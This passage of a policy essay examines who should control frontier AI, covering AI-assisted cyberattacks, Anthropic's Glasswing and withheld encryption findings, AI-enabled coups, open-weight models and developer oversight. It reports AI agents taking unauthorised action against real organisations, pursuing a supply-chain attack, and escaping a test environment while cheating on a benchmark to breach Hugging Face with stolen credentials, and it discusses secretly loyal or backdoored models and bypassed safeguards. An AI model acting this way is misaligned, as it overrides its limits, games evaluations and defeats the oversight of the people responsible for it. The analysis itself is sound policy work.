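Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or access to models through illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Stricter limits on the most capable models would probably have prevented few of these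 attacks. The argument for such limits is about what the same attackers could do with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra if it had no safeguards.

### Fewer developers who could lose control

A developer loses control of an AI system when the system does something its operators don't want and they fail to stop it. This can happen with a model the company has never sold. An article in Lawfare therefore criticises rules that focus on release, because some of the most serious future risks might come from models companies use internally.

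Minor losses of control have already happened at several companies. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In a routine test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to *Updates on AISI's work*. AISI later investigated why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it trusted.

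If organisations with this much expertise make such mistakes, each additional developer probably adds some risk. But four companies had similar failures within a few months, so their risks are probably not independent. Restricting frontier AI to a few developers would also leave it with some of these companies.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. On this view, reducing the number of developers helps only if the careless ones drop out. Someone would have to decide which developers are careless, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in that decision.

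### Time that defenders have to use

The argument about time assumes that dangerous abilities will spread eventually. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for using the delay well. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks each of these measures may have a place, but not as a way to deny access indefinitely.

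A government that wants to limit who can train the world's most capable model can monitor a few enormous computing clusters. If it wants to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict every model above a fixed level of ability, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Controls in that world would become more invasive and less effective. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

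Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and when that ability is widely available. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and limited restrictions on release make it end later. But the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. For example, power grid operators could improve their security, and software companies could build the newest models into defensive products. Suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and governments could stockpile protective equipment. Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers such measures only as a sketch.

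*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation alongside measures that limit what models can do, and Pilz and colleagues had recommended using a lead to build defences. Toner added the claim that restriction without adaptation is a mistake. Toner thought that by 2025 the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

Toner expects that whoever has the best model will be able to defend everyone else against weaker ones in some cases, though not always, as some people hope. Defenders still have to put the model to use, which may be harder for them than for attackers. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on the systems that keep its patients alive,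 while an attacker can try again after a mistake.

The buffer may also be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure companies might take too long to change. Toner is pessimistic about a world where several such threats arrive within a few years, and does not extend the argument to loss of control. Societies have often adapted to criminals with new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

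### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding security flaws for general release, so it tried staged access. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies and open-source developers so that they could find flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports about 50 initial partners. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

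Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic publishes a total of the flaws found and lists some of them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed the figures for 2 November, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, according to Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
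| Valid, after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4 per cent of the valid flaws in the ledger were recorded as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries and marked 15 as fixed.

One reason is that people have to check what the model finds. By 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It then introduced a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This speeds up disclosure by moving work to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, confirming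 six minor vulnerabilities and finding that 19 reports described none.

Garrity doubts that the findings matter as much as Anthropic's launch suggested. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. The low number may mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, but it would also be expected if defenders had found them first.

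The ledger understates the number of repairs, because it covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October, a much larger figure that probably includes many in partners' own products.

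Large software projects have been fixing more flaws. Major technology companies now repair hundreds in a single update, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with speeding up both discovery and repair, but it is unclear how much of this is due to Glasswing. Early access probably helped companies with enough staff to act on the findings much more than it helped volunteer projects. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access for defenders. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered repair the bottleneck.

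Anthropic offered a model of this kind only to Glasswing's partners for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with frontier AI research. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards.

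This arrangement lets the public use most of a model's abilities while only approved defenders get the dangerous ones, but it depends on the safeguards. Amazon researchers reportedly got around them within days, which led the US government to restrict Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous to release. Anyone who can easily get past the safeguards has something close to that version.

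Anthropic also had no control over other developers' models. Within weeks of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity. If that lag held, they would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon they will match the latest jump in ability, so they may take longer. If they kept to that schedule, the buffer ended while thousands of flaws that Anthropic had already reported still had no recorded repair.

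### The weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld findings that their models had helped them make. Their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

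The companies promptly told the US government about the findings and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have also brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US government issued two notices on 2 December that differed in tone. In its own notice, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint notice by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

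The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws. A maintainer usually needs the details of a flaw to repair it. Here the remedy is to switch to existing standards, which organisations can do without knowing how the attack works. Publishing the methods now would mainly help attackers.

It is unclear how long the secret will last. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others can too. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The announcement may also speed up the search, since researchers who know that a weakness exists have more reason to look for it. The companies limited this effect by not naming the algorithms, but that means other organisations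 can't tell which of their systems are most exposed.

The Rupture Brief objects that two AI companies, and the officials they consult, are gaining private knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. Until everyone else has switched to stronger cryptography, this small group may be able to read or forge messages that others believe are secure, and the public cannot check whether it does.

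## What could go wrong when only a few control them?

Keeping a dangerous capability away from criminals does not restrain the people who have it. Anthropic and OpenAI may never misuse the weaknesses they found in encryption, but everyone else has to trust them not to. If AI systems become able to do most of the work of an army, a ministry or a large company, everyone else will have to place far more trust in the people who control those systems.

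### Taking power without supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power illegally, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI would make this easier.

The first is that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. If AI systems do these jobs and obey only the leader, the leader no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry most about armed forces, where a head of state might insist that drones and robots put the leader's commands above the law. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect. After a coup, the new ruler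 could replace the supporters who helped carry it out, so the regime might be unusually hard to remove.

Military work already needs fewer people. The Center for AI Safety cites a report that Project Maven, an American system that combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. If each participant in an illegal operation had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of 2,000 would do so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86 per cent. With 20 participants, it is 2 per cent. The 0.1 per cent rate is invented, and the remaining 20 can still refuse an order, but a plotter would have far fewer people to persuade or deceive.

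AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve their users and obey the law. A chief executive might tell the AI systems that do a company's research to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would help train its successor and could pass the loyalty on, and an army or a ministry might eventually buy a later model that has it. Tests before the purchase might find nothing, because the system would behave normally until it had a chance to act. Researchers have already trained models that hide a behaviour until a particular cue appears. When people do this work, someone has to prepare the training data and colleagues might notice, but this protection weakens as AI takes over the work.

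The third danger is exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could reserve the strongest system for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then use many copies of it to design weapons, plan a coup, influence the public or break into military systems. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters may need only a small part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

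Some of these mechanisms are closer to being possible than others. Armies still consist mostly of people, so no leader can yet do without human soldiers. Exclusive access to a powerful hacking system is much closer, because GPT-6.2 Astra can already break into a well-secured network and leading companies hold unreleased models. Competitors a few months behind would limit how long such an advantage lasts, but a coup might take less time than that.

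Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several groups of people. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised model can't control everything. These measures would work only while the people in charge can't quietly remove them.

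### Power without a coup

A developer could become extremely powerful without breaking any law. Suppose that people worldwide earn $50 trillion a year from their work, AI comes to do half of that work, and a single developer keeps a fifth of the value of what AI does. The developer would take in $5 trillion a year, roughly what the US federal government collects. If ten developers sold equally good systems, competition would lower prices and customers would keep more of the gain. Developers a few months behind the leader therefore limit its economic power too, provided they have enough computing power to serve its customers.

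The developer would also have power over the businesses that use its models. It could cut them off, favour some over others, or see which of their products succeed and then compete with them. People who had lost their jobs to the same models would have little leverage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on an argument that power is widely distributed today because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. If AI can substitute for all of these, people may lose influence as workers, customers and voters even if they keep their rights.

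A rich company can also influence the officials who are supposed to regulate it by hiring them, funding political campaigns and threatening to invest elsewhere. Officials may also depend on it for information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and another group, Redwood Research, data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything. An investigator who relies on a company's records can examine only what the company provides, though the office's questions don't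 establish that OpenAI hid evidence.

Even a well-meaning developer can do widespread harm if everyone uses its model. For example, an AI system for screening job applications might wrongly reject people with an unusual career history. If ten employers use ten different systems, an applicant rejected by one still has nine other chances. If all ten use the same faulty system, they all reject the applicant, and no employer sees a different result that might reveal the mistake.

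A developer has to choose its model's values, including which requests it refuses, how it presents disputed questions and whose interests it puts first when they conflict. Anthropic publishes a constitution that it uses to shape its models, so outsiders can criticise its choices, though they can't easily check how closely the training followed it. Users who dislike one company's choices can switch if there are several developers, but if there is only one, a choice made by a few employees could affect how a billion people learn about politics or history.

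### When better alignment makes misuse easier

Developers try to keep AI systems from acting against people by aligning them. In the narrow technical sense, this means getting a system to try to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that succeeding at this could create a second danger. The paper considers a future AGI that is better than humans at virtually all intellectual work, pursues goals and is powerful enough to dominate humanity.

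A misaligned AGI has goals that its designers did not intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it might take control from humans to pursue its own. An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people who control it, however selfish or malicious. A would-be dictator could not use a system that ignores instructions or turns on its owner, so a plan to seize power with AGI is feasible only if the AGI reliably obeys.

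The first part of this argument is disputed. One objection is that extreme power is no more useful than moderate power for most goals, and that seeking it takes a lot of effort. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system might need little effort to get it, and that extreme power would help with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure, though not with a limited one such as having fun tonight. Another objection is that an AI system might follow many habits suited to particular situations, without any single overriding goal. They reply that a system that counts as AGI could probably plan, and would therefore recognise that power is useful. They consider these replies strong enough to take the risk seriously, but do not claim to have established it.

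Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the risk of losing control of AI trades off against the risk of misuse, to a degree that depends on the alignment technique and on society. In principle, a technique could reduce the risk of losing control without making misuse easier, but they find that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. To reduce that risk, they recommend more robust systems, technical controls that don't rely on the AI's good intentions, and, above all, good governance.

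A developer could train an AI system to refuse to help anyone take power illegally, including the developer's own chief executive. But a system that refuses its developer's instructions may be harder to correct if its training has gone wrong. Anyone who controls the training can also remove the refusal from the next version, so preventing misuse depends on rules that bind the people with access to the weights.

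A coup with AI could also end with nobody in control. The plotters would have to give their AI systems a lot of power quickly, and could not have many people supervise those systems without revealing the plot. If the systems had hidden goals, they would have a good opportunity to pursue them. A single unscrupulous developer could therefore raise the risk of misalignment as well as misuse.

### How experts rate the danger

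In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks from AI in a three-round Delphi study. Participants gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read the others' answers and could then revise their own. They rated severity only for risks within their expertise, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and estimated the probability of each level of harm by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

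They did this for two futures. In one, organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The risk that the study calls power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 in the first future, the fourth-highest average. The risks with the three highest scores are the main dangers of misuse and racing:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
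|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts rated the dangers on both sides of the dilemma as about equally severe. Most of the differences in the table are too small to support a ranking, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The experts expected practical measures to help more against competition between developers than against the concentration of power. One expert called power centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because AI developers are often best placed to capture the technology's benefits.

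When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks worried more of them, at 26.8 per cent. Every expert could answer this question, so the results don't depend on who counted as an expert on which risk.

The 18 per cent figure is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, because the study's definition of power centralisation also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality, and an expert could have reached the catastrophic level by imagining a large financial loss. The experts may also have imagined quite different practical measures, since the study described the measures in only one sentence. Saeri and colleagues say the results summarise what experts believe and acknowledge that bias may have inflated the probabilities. They found agreement with forecasting platforms only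 to within a factor of ten.

The study is more useful for comparing risks than for predicting any of them. It does not support the view that misuse is a much larger danger than concentrated power, or the reverse.

### Who can restrain the people in charge?

Companies design most safeguards for customers, who use a model through a filtered service. Employees may be able to use versions without those filters, and some can change the model itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends an industry-wide standard for this risk. Once AI systems can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could get no significant help from these systems in causing a catastrophe.

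According to the recommendation, this will probably require rules on how staff may use models, and controls or monitoring that employees can't get around. The recommendation explicitly covers the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Few proposals from a developer so directly address the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if competitors don't, so this restriction on its own chief executive is conditional.

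On its own, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The search should also detect training that conflicts with the company's published constitution, which might reveal an attempt to create a secret loyalty. But if the AI that searches the logs is itself compromised, it could overlook the evidence. For this reason, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the risk assessment.

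The people such a system would have to watch make most of the final decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve its risk reports and decide whether development can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the board's members. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already create.

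The policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. At least one external reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. At least 200 employees receive the full reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. These rules make secret wrongdoing harder, but the policy is voluntary, and the board can change it if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it.

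A supplier can also try to restrain a government. In 2026 Anthropic clashed with the US defence department over the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to the Center for AI Safety, Project Maven used Anthropic's model, but the company refused to let its AI select and kill targets without human involvement because it considered the technology too unreliable to avoid harming Americans. The department cancelled the contract and eventually reached an agreement with OpenAI that allowed this use.

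Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the department was still able to find another supplier. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, its refusal might have prevented the use, but a private company would then have been deciding what weapons an elected government could have. Following the advice to buy from several suppliers protects a government against a secretly disloyal model, but it also lets a government with bad intentions replace any developer that refuses to cooperate.

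### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are often the first to know that a company is taking a dangerous risk. A dispute over their ability to warn others arose in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 1 October OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

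A week later, the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information for a news article about AI designs that are harder to monitor, and said they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote separately that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. ABC News reports that he considered this communication part of his job.

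Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In the letter, the three said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had been allowed to use for recruitment. She had asked for her access to be removed, but the IT department had failed to do it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

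OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what each researcher had done. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

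*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 Democratic House members that added more detail. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages would make this hard to verify, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, so they are weak evidence of a leak.

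The public evidence is not enough to decide who is right, and the two accounts may be partly compatible. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. This makes an honest mistake or misunderstanding more likely, and casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that the policies were clear. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by letting an independent person examine its evidence.

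The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever the reason for them. Korbak and colleagues fear that their former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts are allowed. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules and urged it to keep its promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. In their letter, the House members asked the company not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees' warning had no effect even though they raised it inside the company, as a company would want.

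### One holder or ten

As an invented example, suppose that a single holder of the most powerful AI has a 5 per cent chance of abusing it to seize power. Suppose also that with ten holders, who can expose and resist one another, the chance that anyone succeeds is 1 per cent. Each holder also has an independent chance, d, of causing a disaster, for example by losing control of a system. If a is the chance that someone seizes power and n is the number of holders, the chance of at least one of these bad outcomes is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − d)ⁿ.

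| Disaster risk of each holder | One holder | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95% | 10.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.0% |

One holder is safer than ten if each holder's risk of disaster is 1 per cent, but ten are safer if it is 0.1 per cent. The two arrangements are equally risky at about 0.46 per cent. Nobody can currently measure a real developer's risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that figure.

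The sum treats an abuse of power and a disaster as equally bad. If an abuse of power is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a disaster, ten holders are the better choice even when each has a 1 per cent risk of disaster. How bad each outcome is depends partly on whether people could recover from it. A country can rebuild after a disaster that kills a million people, but its citizens may never remove a ruler whose soldiers and police are machines. But a loss of control that ended in human extinction would be permanent and worse than any dictatorship.

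The sum also leaves out the unilateralist's curse and how competition, shared defences and common flaws affect the risk of disaster. Ten holders may not restrain one another. They might agree to divide power among themselves, or one might pull so far ahead that the others can no longer restrain it.

Effective checks could make a single holder much less dangerous. If they reduced its chance of abusing power from 5 to 2 per cent, and its disaster risk was 0.1 per cent, the total would be 2.1 per cent, almost the same as with ten holders. Such checks would have to constrain the holder's own leaders. Anthropic has recommended checks of this kind but has not unconditionally promised them. A government could impose them on a company, but if the holder were a state-run project, the government would have to impose them on itself.

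## What does open release protect, and what does it put at risk?

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone with enough hardware hold the model, which spreads control much further than going from one holder to ten. The developer can't choose who the holders are or reverse the release later. The benefit is that neither the developer nor its government can take the model away from people who already have it. The AI industry split over this tradeoff in the summer of 2026, after the open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models.

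### What users gain from having the weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, most of them American, published an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the first version of that letter. The Trump administration was then debating how to respond to the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models.

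The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition. A start-up or university can build on a published model without paying to train one. Several hosting companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Most corporate work doesn't need the most capable model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests. That would limit a leading developer's power over routine work, though not over tasks that only its model can do.

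Open weights also protect users from losing a model they rely on, because people who have downloaded it can keep running it whatever its developer or a government decides. When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June, customers had no copy to run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, considered its removal a good reason for the industry to worry about limits on open models. Countries that rely on foreign suppliers may want the same protection. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, a post for the digital rights group Access Now, presents openness as a route to long-term independence.

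This independence has limits. Most users still have to rent the hardware for a large model, so a company that stops depending on a developer may start depending on a cloud provider. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all sell cloud computing, signed the letter. Developers also often withhold the fine-tuning and software that make a model useful, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out.

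Outside researchers can do more with the weights than with a closed service. They can examine the calculations inside the model, retrain it to see whether a safeguard survives, and repeat an experiment after the developer has retired the model. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that a wide community of researchers would find and fix more weaknesses. Even with the weights, researchers can't see how a behaviour arose if the developer keeps the training data secret. The models they study are also usually some months behind the frontier, so researchers may miss dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

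The letter argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. The signatories acknowledge that modified copies of a published model are hard to trace or reverse, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

### Who signed the letter

By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, both signed during the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls it the only frontier developer that declined.

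Many signatories would profit if there were more open models. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from any model that increases demand for them. Hugging Face distributes open models, Meta and Mistral develop them, and DoorDash uses them to run its business. On 27 July Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want regulators to support open models as a means of defence, but Nvidia said at the launch that the world needs closed models too.

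Anthropic has a commercial interest against open release, because cheap open models compete with the service it sells. OpenAI has the same interest but signed the open-weights letter. Signing required little of OpenAI, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Amazon signed too, although State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon also develops an open-weight model. The long list of signatories is good evidence that many companies want cheap models that they can control. We can't infer much about safety from it, because few of these companies would bear the losses from a catastrophe that a released model made possible.

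### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, one of the letter's original signatories, had urgently needed an open model less than two weeks before the letter came out. In mid-July 2026 it discovered that autonomous AI agents had spent a weekend inside some of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

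When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reports. According to Axios, the models had broken out of a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had raised the alarm. Its staff then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agents had done, including which credentials they had touched and which actions were decoys. The staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the work involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

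Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. Hugging Face said the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials and the record of the attack also never left the company during the analysis.

In this case an open-weight model did useful defensive work that closed models had refused. It didn't need to be the best model, as long as it was available at once and could read logs well enough. However, the providers of the closed models chose to restrict such work, and they can make exceptions for defenders they trust. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Such a programme helps only organisations that join before an attack and are willing to send sensitive evidence to an outside company. Here, that company might have been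 the one whose agents had broken in.

In the breach, OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI had kept control of its weights. But OpenAI could respond by tightening its own test environment. If thousands of organisations had been running copies of a model with the same tendencies, each would have had to tighten its own.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. The company has an interest in this advice because it distributes such models, but the advice also follows from its experience.

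Attackers can use open models as well. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. One open model helped a victim and another helped an attacker, but two incidents are too few to show which kind of help is more common or affects outcomes more.

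### What the developer gives up

In Anthropic's reply to the letter, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he argued that a dangerous model may be riskier with open weights than when offered through a service, because the developer can hardly apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw it.

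Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and can run it without the classifiers that screen them, since these are separate programs. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a recent Z.ai model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

When a safeguard fails on a closed service, the developer may still detect the misuse by monitoring requests. Anthropic could detect 24,000 fraudulent accounts because their requests passed through its machines. A developer that sees someone planning an attack can close the account, warn the target and improve its filters. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this monitoring and may learn about misuse only from the victims. Releasing a safer version also doesn't change the copies already in use.

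Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that users can't easily remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information about biological threats out of the training data before training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats, and the filtering did not noticeably weaken their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and filtering may work less well in biology once a model can deduce what its developer left out. It is also hard to apply to hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

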